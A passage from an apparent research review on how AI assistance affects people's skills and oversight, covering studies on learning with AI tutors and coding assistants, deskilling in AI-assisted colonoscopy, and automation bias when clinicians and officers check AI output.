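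These gaps are between randomly assigned groups, so the assistant's presence caused them, apart from any distortion due to exclusions. But participants chose how to use the assistant. In the second experiment, participants who said they had mostly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, and those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI (77%). The 37 people who said they hadn't used the assistant at all solved 89%, although their practice was much like that of the group without AI. They were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the three easy problems had shown no significant difference. The people who asked for hints may have differed in the same way, so their score doesn't show that hints are harmless.

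The comparison group in all three experiments practised actively, and no group went without practice. The results therefore show that people with AI learned less, or tried less hard afterwards, than people who practised alone, but not that anyone became worse at fractions than when they arrived. Participants who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the final problems than on the opening ones, but the opening problems all took one step and two of the three final problems took more. One final problem was also repeated from the practice set, so it did not test participants on a new case.

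### Logic puzzles and the misleading middle score

*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested people on puzzles of similar difficulty before and after a period in which some of them could use AI. In each puzzle, the 124 participants had to put six objects in order using five clues, and a correct solution earned one point. They worked alone for about eight minutes, then for twenty minutes in one of three randomly assigned groups, and then alone again. During the twenty minutes, one group had no AI. The other two could ask a simulated AI for an object's correct position, and each request deducted 0.1 points in one group and 0.18 in the other.

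Wu and colleagues measured performance as the number of correctly placed objects per minute. All three groups improved between the first and last periods, by 1.95 objects per minute without AI, 1.66 with expensive help and 1.32 with cheap help. The evidence that cheap help led to less improvement than no AI is weak (one-sided p below 0.10, a looser standard than researchers normally use). In the last period the groups were equally accurate, but the cheap-help group took about 112 seconds per puzzle and the group without AI about 92. If cheap help did any harm here, it was that people's speed improved less.

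Wu and colleagues also used everyone's score in the middle period to predict their score in the last one. The predictions were too high by an average of 0.22 objects per minute for people who had asked for help, and too low by 0.15 for people who hadn't. A single rule fitted to everyone tends to err in opposite directions for groups like these, so the gap of 0.37 between the two groups' errors is more informative than either error alone. A manager who judged staff by their results with AI would similarly overrate those who had relied on it.

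This second finding doesn't come from random assignment, because people chose whether to ask for help. Of the 82 who could ask, 33 never did, and people who find puzzles hard may be more likely to ask. Wu and colleagues tried to account for this by estimating each person's initial ability. After that adjustment, the number of requests was unrelated to improvement. People who spent a larger share of their time working alone before asking improved more, but they also chose how long to wait.

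### When the best assisted players do worse alone

Li, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance*, found that assisted scores can even point in the wrong direction. In one of their two studies, 111 people played the end of a game of Othello, a board game in which players capture each other's discs, while chatting with an AI assistant that would give the best next move on request. Each person then played two similar endgames without the assistant. Another 100 people played all three endgames without AI.

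Players who had the assistant finished with an average of 27.26 of the 64 discs, compared with 21.52 for players without it. In the two later games, when the assistant was gone, those who had used it averaged only 0.25 discs more than the others (95% interval −0.58 to +1.09), so any average harm was probably less than one disc. Li and colleagues recruited both groups through the same channels but do not report assigning players at random, so this comparison is weaker than the one in the fraction experiments.

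Among the 97 players who had an AI assistant and finished every game, those who did better with the assistant tended to do worse without it. The rank correlation was ρ = −0.307, where −1 means the two rankings are exact opposites and 0 means they have no consistent relationship. Li and colleagues counted 29 of these players as successful with the assistant, and 11 of them also did well on their own. Of the 68 counted as unsuccessful with it, 45 did well on their own.

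The negative correlation describes differences among the players who had AI. As a group, they did about as well later as those who hadn't used it, so the correlation does not mean that AI made people worse. Players who often asked for the next move tended to score higher with the assistant and lower without it, while those who often explained their own thinking did no better with it but did better afterwards. One player, whose assisted score came largely from the assistant, typed "where?!" and then "now?" four times, narrowly won the assisted game, and was well below the median in the later ones.

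Players chose how to talk to the assistant, so Li and colleagues describe these findings as associations. Players who explain their moves may simply be those who look at the board more carefully. Self-assessment would not have been a reliable measure of skill. Players who had used AI rated their success in the last unaided game higher than the other group rated theirs, although they had played no better.

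### How long the effects last

In all three experiments, people took the unaided test in the same session as their work with the AI, often only minutes later. A low score may mean that they learned less, or that they were making less effort because the work suddenly felt slow. Liu and colleagues suggest that instant answers change people's sense of how long a task should take. If so, the effect might be gone the next morning or build up with daily use. Their experiments don't show which, and none of the three establishes a lasting loss of skill.

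Longer studies have other gaps. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), a paper on how checking AI output affects later judgment, cites a four-week study in which people's unaided accuracy on new claims fell, even though talking to an AI had improved their judgments while they had access to it. The study had no comparison group, so the fall could also reflect boredom or harder claims. It was also too short to measure the outcome the paper is concerned with, which is unaided judgment months after practice, on topics people have not practised.

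To measure whether a role has changed people's skill, researchers would have to test them without AI before they start using it, randomly assign them to work with or without it, and test them again months later. Extra tests along the way would show when a skill starts to fade, but each test is also practice, and a few might be enough to preserve the skill. Some people in each group would therefore have to skip the extra tests.

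## Cooperating with AI to form a decision

A person can often use the same software either to cooperate with an AI system or to verify its output. An officer in the benefits office who asks the system which months of income look unusual is cooperating, because the judgment is still open. If she then asks whether the warehouse worker should get the allowance, and looks for faults in the reply, she is verifying. Officers therefore set their own role with each request, so installing the software does not settle it.

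### Which steps the person keeps

To decide the warehouse worker's application, somebody has to read the figures on his payslips, notice that March differs from the other months, find out why, and judge whether back pay counts as regular income. An officer who cooperates with the software practices only the steps she does herself.

Suppose the software marks unusual months and the officer explains them. She may become very good at this, because she now sees more odd payslips in a week than she used to find in a month. But she no longer looks for them herself. If an employer spreads the back pay over two months and the software marks neither, she has to notice the problem with a skill she hasn't used for a year. If another office had its officers read the payslips and used the software to look up the rules on back pay, the officers would keep the habit of noticing problems but might forget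 the rules.

An overall test score can therefore hide a loss at one step behind a gain at another. The steps also depend on each other. Copying figures from payslips is dull, but it makes the officer look at every month. An office that automates the copying may unintentionally stop her from noticing what the payslips show.

### Learning an unfamiliar programming library

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested how an AI assistant affects people learning something new at work. They did the research at Anthropic, which sells AI coding tools. Their 52 participants all programmed in Python at least once a week, but none had used Trio, a library (ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. The participants had up to 35 minutes to write both a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run and a function that retrieves records and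 handles missing ones.

Everyone could read the instructions and search the web. A randomly chosen half also had a chat assistant that could see their code and would write a complete, correct solution if asked. Afterwards, everyone took a quiz on Trio without AI. They had to find errors, work out what a piece of code does, and explain the ideas behind the library, but they did not have to write code.

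The group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67%. (Shen and Tamkin also give the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which would be about 15 percentage points, not 17.) The difference was roughly three quarters of a standard deviation, with p = 0.01. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time, but it did help people finish. All 26 participants who had it completed both tasks, whereas four of the 26 without it ran out of time on the second.

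Shen and Tamkin think that the group without AI learned more because it ran into more errors and had to resolve them. The median participant encountered three errors without AI and one with it. Some errors were typing mistakes, which taught participants nothing. Others came from misunderstanding how Trio runs functions, and it was hard to fix those without learning an idea that the quiz later tested. The gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors and smallest on questions about reading code. This fits the view that people learn the steps they do themselves, since both groups read code but the group without AI did most of the debugging. However, Shen and Tamkin had not planned this breakdown, so it is weaker evidence than the overall result.

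None of the participants knew Trio beforehand, so the result concerns reduced learning, not deskilling. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody checked what the participants remembered a month later. The participants also received a flat fee of $150 and instructions to work as fast as they could, and most would never need Trio again. A programmer who had to maintain Trio code for the next two years might use the same assistant differently.

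#### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the people who had AI into six patterns of use.

| Pattern | What the programmers did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | Asked for code and handed it in | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Progressive reliance | Asked a question or two, then left all the coding to the assistant | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
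| Iterative debugging | Asked the assistant again and again to check or repair their code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |
| Generation, then comprehension | Took the assistant's code, then asked questions until they understood it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Code with explanation | Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Conceptual inquiry | Asked only about ideas, and wrote and fixed the code themselves | 7 | 65% | 22 min |

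The twelve people in the first three rows averaged about 33%, and the twelve in the last three about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI. The experiment can't establish that an assistant does no harm to people who ask it for explanations, because Shen and Tamkin randomly assigned access to the assistant but not the way people used it. Experienced programmers scored higher in both groups, and they may also be more inclined to ask about ideas and write the code themselves. The groups are also tiny, and the 86% is the average of only two people.

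The people who had the assistant debug their code scored lowest and were also the slowest. They kept working on the code themselves and asked the assistant for help up to fifteen times, but they relied on it to find the faults, which may explain their low scores. Alternatively, they may have asked so often because they were struggling from the start, in which case the scores mostly reflect who asks for help and are little evidence of what the help does.

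Typing out the assistant's code by hand did not work as a remedy. Participants who did this took longer than those who pasted the code, but their quiz scores were about the same.

The assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model by 2026 standards, and responded only when participants asked it something in a chat window. Some participants spent several minutes writing a single question, which probably made them think about the task. A coding agent requires much less of this effort, so Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning further, but they did not test one.

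### Tutors and explanations that leave something to do

If the pattern of use matters, designers could build the better patterns into the software instead of relying on users to choose them. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tried this in a field experiment, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. During mathematics practice, some pupils used an unrestricted GPT-4 tutor that would give them the answer. Others used a tutor that had been given hints from their teachers and instructed not to reveal the solution. A third group had no AI.

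In maths practice, pupils with the unrestricted tutor scored 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those with the hint tutor scored 127% higher. All the pupils then sat an exam without AI. Those who had used the unrestricted tutor scored 17% lower than the group that had never had AI, while those who had used the hint tutor did about as well as that group. The hint tutor's restrictions had largely removed the harm, but its pupils' gains in practice did not carry over to the exam.

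Explanations can also be designed to help people learn. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025) gave people short descriptions of fictional characters and asked which of seven exercises would suit each one best. Natalie, for example, is 62 and retired, wants to build muscle and become more flexible, and likes indoor group activities. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI suggests pilates.

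An ordinary explanation lists everything that makes pilates suitable for Natalie, including that she can do it indoors. Someone who was about to choose resistance training learns nothing from that, since it can also be done indoors. A *contrastive* explanation covers only the differences between the recommendation and the answer people are likely to have in mind. In this case, the explanation is that resistance training may build more muscle, but pilates does more for flexibility, which Natalie also wants. Buçinca and colleagues predicted the likely human answer with a simple model trained on the choices of people who had worked without help.

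The analysis covers 628 participants. Each made five choices alone, then fourteen with one kind of support or none, then five more alone. The AI was right about 71% of the time, compared with about 30% for unaided people in earlier trials. On the last five choices, after adjustment for scores on the first five, people who had seen contrastive explanations chose correctly 47% of the time, compared with 39% for those who had seen ordinary explanations and 32% for those who had never had AI.

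The 8-point advantage over ordinary explanations was statistically significant, but it amounts to less than half a question per person on a five-question test, and participants took the test in the same session. Ordinary explanations did not help significantly more than no AI after Buçinca and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons.

People without AI are a weak comparison group because they received no explanations during the fourteen practice choices. A textbook page on exercise might have helped them as much as the AI helped the others. Buçinca and colleagues also excluded people who had scored below 20%, but only if they had AI, which may have widened the gap between the groups. The comparison between the two kinds of explanation doesn't have this problem.

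It is less clear whether predicting people's likely answer caused the benefit. In another version, the software compared its suggestion with a randomly chosen exercise, and people later scored 41%. The 6-point gap between this version and the version that used predictions was only marginally significant. Some of the benefit may come from a shorter explanation that puts two options side by side.

These participants were closer to verifying than to cooperating, because they saw the AI's suggestion before they chose. In one version, however, participants chose first, and the software then compared its suggestion with their choice. Their score of 43% was not significantly different from the 47%, but they felt less competent and less free in their decisions. The contrastive idea would suit cooperation just as well. The benefits software could show the officer two readings of the March payslip,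 a pay rise or back pay, and identify the document that would show which is correct.

### Colonoscopy with markings on the screen

The programmers, pupils and online participants were all learning something. Experts might instead lose skills they already have, as the doctors in the Polish colonoscopy study may have done.

The doctor inspects the lining of the bowel on a monitor as she slowly withdraws the camera, and the software draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, a growth that may or may not be an adenoma. She then looks more closely and decides whether to remove it. This is a fairly pure form of cooperation, since the software contributes while the doctor is still searching and she makes every decision. The software helps only with spotting possible polyps, and she still steers the camera, opens out the folds of the bowel, judges what she sees and cuts.

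Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced such software at the end of 2021. As part of a trial, the clinics used the software on some days and not on others, so their doctors regularly worked both with and without it. The team could therefore compare examinations on the days without AI with examinations from before the software was introduced. Each of the nineteen doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

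Doctors found an adenoma in 28.4% of examinations (226 of 795) in the three months before the AI software was introduced, and in 22.4% (145 of 648) on days without AI in the three months after. The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so the data are consistent with both a slight drop and an alarming one.

On the days with AI, the same doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of 734 examinations. That is more than they found on the days without it, but no more than they had found alone a few months earlier. The doctors may have become worse at noticing adenomas, with the software making up for part of the loss. But both rates would also have been low if the later patients had fewer adenomas, even if the doctors' skill had not changed.

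Budzyń and colleagues add that, if they are right about the loss, the software may improve detection less than randomised trials suggest. Those trials found that it raises detection by about 8 percentage points on average, but the doctors who worked without AI on one day may have used it the day before. If this made them less attentive, part of the software's apparent benefit is a decline in how well they performed without it.

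#### What else changed that winter

Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The clinics used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. This makes the two periods harder to compare, because the patients may have been different and the doctors were busier. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), thought that tiredness or lack of time could account for the lower detection rate.

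The later patients were also slightly younger, with a median age of 59 compared with 62, and the doctors found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and in 14.8% of younger ones. But more of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas. After adjusting for age and sex, Budzyń and colleagues still found that the odds of detecting an adenoma were 31% lower in the second period (95% interval 11% to 47%).

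This adjustment makes a simple difference in age or sex an unlikely explanation, but it divides patients only into those above and below 60. The clinics had no record of why 37% of the patients needed the examination. The team also had no data on how long the doctors spent looking, so it can't tell whether they looked less carefully or just for less time. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds the season as a possible cause, since the first period fell mostly in autumn and the second in winter.

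The clinic with the highest rate beforehand, 39.7%, had the largest fall, about 12 points. Part of that fall would probably have happened without any software, because unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones (regression to the mean).

Even if the drop is real, it may not be a loss of skill. These doctors had an average of 27 years of experience, and three months is a very short time to forget something practised for that long. Osmani suggested that they might only have changed their habits. Budzyń and colleagues themselves describe doctors becoming less motivated, less focused and less responsible when they work without the software, which is closer to a lapse in attention than a loss of ability. Testing the doctors on recorded examinations with known adenomas, with plenty of time to watch them, could show which it was.

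### Replies and later studies

The study drew several letters to the journal. One, by Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), has the same title as the study, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They object to the word "deskilling" and propose "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to others. A doctor who relies on the boxes might spend more effort exposing hidden parts of the bowel or deciding which growths matter. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills needed when the software is absent or wrong, and recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately.

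The argument is sound in principle, but nobody has shown that the Polish doctors reallocated anything. The study doesn't report that they got better at any part of the examination. The number of advanced adenomas (the larger or more dangerous ones) they found stayed almost exactly the same, at about 0.06 per examination, so there is no sign that they missed more of these or that they successfully redirected their attention to them.

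In the same correspondence, Levartovsky and Kopylov cite an eye-tracking experiment in which doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when the software was on. They suspect that doctors wait for a box to appear instead of searching the whole picture. They worry most about trainees, who might never learn to search thoroughly. Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied that they had meant only to generate hypotheses, and that only carefully designed trials could show whether the effect is real.

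Yuichi Mori also took part in a larger study in Norway. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed thirteen doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

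The six experienced doctors found one in 28.3% of examinations before they used the software, 26.7% while they used it and 27.2% after they stopped. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rates were 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's unaided rate changed significantly, so the doctors had apparently neither gained nor lost skill.

This is reassuring, but it does not rule out a loss of skill. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a true fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one in Poland. The less experienced doctors did their last phase an average of about seventeen months after their first, and what they learned in between could have hidden a loss. The Norwegian measure did not count growths under 5 millimetres. Many of the extra adenomas found with the software are very small, so a doctor could have stopped noticing them without the result changing.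 The experienced doctors also did no better with the software than without it. Some of them may have paid it little attention and so kept practising their own detection skills.

Pedersen and colleagues also emphasise that their doctors had stopped using the software altogether before the last phase, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The Polish effect might therefore be a habit of waiting for the software's box, which wears off after a while without it. If so, the doctors' underlying skill may have survived, but hospitals would still have a problem when the software failed. It is more likely to fail for an afternoon than for a year, and an afternoon would be too short for the habit to wear off.

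For three years, a Japanese team followed doctors who alternated between working with and without the software, and found that their unaided detection did not decline. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026) reports that the doctors with high detection rates kept their improved performance in examinations without AI, possibly because they had learned from it. It also acknowledges that, because the doctors did both kinds of examination throughout, the software's direct effect is hard to separate from any skill they gained by using it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* (2026), a review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent, which seems right. The Polish result is a reason to test unaided detection in hospitals that use the software, but it does not establish that doctors who work with AI lose their skill.

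### Cases where unaided skill rose

Trainees might also learn from detection software. Each box it draws gives them immediate feedback on whether they saw what was there, which a supervisor watching their technique may not always provide. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) compared three doctors who had trained with the software to three who had trained without it. All six had completed at least 500 supervised colonoscopies. The study covered the first 1,000 examinations that each doctor then performed without AI.

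The doctors who had trained with AI found adenomas in 35.5% of their patients, compared with 30.3% for the other doctors. They also found more sessile lesions, flat growths that are easy to overlook (12.5% compared with 7.1%). They seem to have spent about a minute longer on the inspection, although the inspection time was missing for more than a third of the patients. Orzeszko and colleagues suggest that the doctors learned to look more thoroughly because of the frequent alerts during training.

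The study included six thousand patients but only six doctors, so its percentages are less precise as a comparison of doctors than they look. The doctors were also not randomly assigned to their training. If one of the three in the AI group was unusually careful, she could account for much of the difference. Still, the study shows that some people who learned with the software became good without it, which is evidence against never-skilling being inevitable.

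In a 2023 paper, Minkyu Shin and colleagues used a Go program stronger than any human to rate 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The quality of the professionals' decisions changed little for decades, then rose after 2016, when AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players and other players began to study with such programs. After that, they also made more moves that nobody had tried before. Professionals play their official games without AI, so their unaided performance improved.

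The timing does not prove that the programs caused the improvement, and players may have memorised some of the programs' favourite openings. Still, it is hard to think of anything else that would have improved a whole profession so suddenly. But players use AI in an unusual way. A player makes all her own moves during the game and consults the program at home, where she can compare its choice with hers and ask what would have happened next. She loses no practice at any step. She also can't use the program to avoid the work of understanding a move, because she will play her next opponent without it. An officer with forty applications to decide by five o'clock, by contrast, has reason to use the software to save time.

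In a 2025 working paper, Steven Randazzo and colleagues studied people under conditions closer to hers. They examined how 244 management consultants used GPT-4 to solve a business problem, and distinguished three ways of working. "Cyborgs" went back and forth with the AI throughout the task, questioning and extending its output. "Centaurs" did most of the work themselves and used the AI for selected parts. "Self-automators" gave the AI the task and accepted the result with little change.

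According to Randazzo and colleagues, the centaurs deepened their knowledge of the business field, the cyborgs became better at working with AI, and the self-automators gained neither kind of skill. Centaurs and cyborgs both cooperated with the AI but gained different skills, so people who want to learn the field itself may do better to keep whole steps for themselves than to share every step with the AI. But the consultants chose how to work, and those who kept the most for themselves may have known the most to begin with. The researchers also drew their conclusions from how the consultants worked, not from a later test without AI, which would be needed to count the gains as upskilling in the sense used here.

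### Assistance as the safe choice

In *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills*, La Malfa, Meegahapola and colleagues (2026) draw on 8,356 risk scenarios. Workers lose skills or the ability to oversee the AI in 21.3% of them, and in 97% of these cases the AI assists the worker rather than replacing her. On this basis, they dispute the common view in organisations that assistance is the responsible way to use AI because a person stays involved and keeps working on the task.

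The harms in these scenarios are hypothetical. La Malfa and colleagues took 2,078 tasks from an American database of occupations and had the language model GPT-4o-mini describe up to five things that might go wrong if an AI agent took part in each. The model also labelled every scenario as assistance or full automation. Forty-five workers then each rated ten scenarios from their own occupations and found them plausible, with an average rating of 4.03 out of 5. La Malfa and colleagues say clearly that the percentages do not estimate how often anything happens in real workplaces.

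The study's definition of automation also helps explain the 97%. It counts a task as automated only if an agent does it without any worker. Automation scenarios therefore include no one whose skill could fade, so almost all scenarios about fading skill must involve assistance. The figure doesn't show that assistance is worse for skill than automation. Bainbridge's operators lost skill because the plant ran without them, and an officer who still explains unusual payslips gets more practice than one whose office has automated every explanation.

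The mapping is more useful as a list of things to look for. The Trio experiment gives firmer grounds for doubting that assistance is safe by itself, because the programmers had an assistant, not a replacement, and still learned less on average. But the Turkish pupils with the hint tutor lost little or nothing, and the Go players gained.

In most of the scenarios about fading skill (1,420 of 1,782), the workers gradually stop questioning what the agent produces and stop forming their own judgment. By that point the AI decides and the workers approve, so they are no longer cooperating, although nobody has changed their job description.

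## Verifying AI outputs before they take effect

Many organisations choose to have the AI draft decisions and a person approve them. In a benefits office, for example, the officer who approves refusal letters needs to be able to find an error in a letter she did not write, and she needs the authority and the time to reject it.

In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues set four conditions for effective oversight. The overseer must have the power to change what happens, know enough about the situation to recognise and reduce risks, be in control of her own actions, and intend to do the job properly. They warn against "pseudo-options", choices that only seem to make a difference. An officer has a pseudo-option if her team leader routinely sends out the letters she rejects. Lack of time can have the same effect, because each rejection means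 someone has to decide the application by hand.

### When checking is easier than producing

Some answers are hard to find but easy to test. Solving a difficult sudoku may take an hour, but checking a completed one takes a minute. Some of the officer's checks are like this. If the draft gives the rent and the contract page where it appears, she can open that page and compare the figures.

The warehouse worker's refusal letter is much harder to check. Every sentence in it may be true, since his March pay was above the limit. The mistake is that it leaves out the employer's note about back pay, which the officer will find only if she reads the file much as she would have without a draft. Omissions generally take longer to find than false statements because nothing in the output points to them.

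Verifying saves time only if V + rP < P, where P is the time needed to decide an application by hand, V is the time needed to check a draft, and r is the share of drafts that the officer refuses and then decides herself. Suppose P is 30 minutes and r is 10%. Checking then saves time only if it takes less than 27 minutes. If the office bought the software to halve the time per application, it can allow only 12 minutes for each check, even if an officer needs longer to find the employer's note.

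In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), Faas, Kerstan and colleagues gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers against a sample solution, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer anyway, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They had a better experience when they concentrated on borderline cases, or used what they knew of the AI's weaknesses to look for points it had awarded wrongly. These shortcuts depend on knowing where the AI tends to fail, which can change with an update.

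### Experts and beginners shown wrong advice

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that neither expertise nor instruction prevents automation bias. The automated aids it covered are now outdated, but newer experiments with medical images and chatbots have mostly found the same bias.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious an image looks. Each image came with a rating supposedly made by an AI system. The first ten of these ratings were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

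| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped a lot, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the images that came with wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the AI was simulated, so the experiment measured how people respond to advice they believe comes from a machine. The radiologists rated no images without a suggestion, so the gap between the columns combines the benefit of right suggestions with the harm of wrong ones. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 healthcare professionals that separates the two. Wrong AI advice reduced their diagnostic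 accuracy significantly below baseline.

Experts may resist some kinds of wrong advice completely. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulging arteries in brain scans with and without AI. Inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI, but in only 7 of 30 when the AI had wrongly marked a harmless feature. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI, though 30 readings are too few to rule out a moderate effect.

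Software can also mislead by leaving a cancer unmarked. In *Automation bias in action* (2026), Taib, Partridge and colleagues had ten British breast-screening readers assess 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI system. The system marked suspicious regions and left the decision to the readers, so they were closer to cooperating with it than to verifying its output. On the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 cases in which the system had wrongly marked healthy tissue, readers correctly cleared 39% with AI, up from 21% without it.

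Readers can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but to check an unmarked image they have to search all of it, which may be why the missing marks did more harm than the false ones. However, the readers always did the round with AI second, and both changes would also have occurred if they had become less willing to call women back for further tests. *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, an article on the trade website AuntMinnie, reports that the marks also slowed readers down, from a median of 25 seconds on cases with no marks to 34 seconds on cases with four or more.

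In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists with AI support spent more time on suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast, and they detected cancer more accurately. Looking less at unmarked tissue is efficient when the software has marked the cancer, but it puts radiologists at risk of missing any cancer the software didn't mark.

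#### Physicians with a chatbot

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a summer 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors.

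The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the others scored 84.9%. After adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If all the harm fell on the three cases with errors, scores on those cases dropped by about 28 points. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted the chatbot.

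The researchers wrote the diagnostic errors themselves and measured how physicians responded to them, so it matters less here that models newer than GPT-4o make fewer errors. The course did not fully protect the physicians who took it, but it may have helped. The trial couldn't test this because it had no untrained group. It also had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none.

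### Rare errors and laborious checks

A 2017 review of 40 studies by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera found automation bias even when people had only one task, though researchers had previously thought it arose only when people had several at once. These single tasks were typically diagnostic and had high verification complexity, which is roughly the mental effort it takes to confirm that an automated aid is right. Someone who has to keep many facts in mind has less attention left for doubting the aid's answer and saves more work by accepting it. However, the review compared tasks from different studies, and these differed in more than how hard they were to check.

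Errors are also easier to miss when they are rare. In an experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for tools, much as baggage screeners search for weapons. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. They had no automated aid, so rarity alone was enough to increase the misses.

Good software makes errors rare. Suppose an officer spends ten minutes checking each drafted letter and catches every error. She finds an error about every three hours if one draft in 20 is wrong, but only every 33 hours, or about once a week, if one in 200 is. Each check is then less likely to find an error, and she has more reason to trust the next draft because she has seen so many correct ones. Even if she starts to catch a smaller share of the errors, fewer can still get through in total because the software makes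 fewer.

The advice was wrong in 30% of the main set of mammograms and in half of the cases given to the physicians who received flawed recommendations. If automation bias increases when errors are rare, these experiments may understate how often people follow rare errors at work. But the participants knew their mistakes would not harm patients, so they may have checked the advice less carefully than they would in a hospital.

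It takes almost no effort to generate another draft with AI, but somebody has to spend time checking it. *Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI-written course materials, describes how this can undermine a "verified" label. Students trusted the materials because a tutor they knew had checked them. If the material grows faster than the time the tutor has to check it, the label may remain after the checks have become cursory, and students who rely on it will be less likely to find the errors themselves. The study recommends recording who checked what, and when. Fatigue makes the problem worse, especially when an AI agent asks the same person for approval all day.

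### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

An officer who has written down "award" before reading the software's draft will notice if the draft is a refusal, and will have a reason to find out why. If she hadn't first reached her own decision, she might not question the draft.

Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this remedy in 2021, along with two other forms of *cognitive forcing*, small obstacles that make people think before they accept advice. Their 199 participants chose ingredient swaps to reduce the carbohydrates in a meal, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before they saw the advice, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. Overall, participants relied on wrong advice less with these obstacles than when they saw the advice and an explanation immediately, but they still sometimes relied on it. They gave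 the worst ratings to the designs that reduced this reliance most. People who enjoy demanding thinking benefited more from the designs than people who don't.

When an AI's advice is good, it may matter less whether people see it before or after forming their own judgement. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues compared clinicians who saw an AI's diagnosis before giving their own with clinicians who saw it afterwards. Both groups did better than clinicians who used conventional resources, and the two groups did not differ significantly from each other.

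People can also abandon a judgment they have already recorded. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, radiology residents rated mammograms and could revise their ratings after seeing the AI's assessment. They changed some ratings because the AI had highlighted something they had overlooked, and others because they trusted the AI more than themselves. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was greater trust in the AI.

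*How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) gives a possible reason why this remedy is incomplete. The person and the system still analyse the case separately, so the person has to work backwards from the AI's finished output to make sense of it. The paper has no data of its own to support this argument, but the argument fits the residents' behaviour.

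Judging first also takes up the time that verifying was supposed to save. An officer who properly decides each application before opening the draft does all of her old work and then compares the results, so she is cooperating with the AI rather than verifying its output. Guessing first would be faster, but she may guess without reading the employer's note.

### Required and voluntary checks

An interface can ask people to check the AI's claims instead of asking them for a judgment. In *Chat but Verify* (2026), Liao and Sundar tested this with 477 people and an AI assistant that spread misinformation. They randomly assigned participants to an interface that had no verification feature, showed one only as a cue, required people to use it, or let them choose whether to use it. They also varied how conversational the assistant was.

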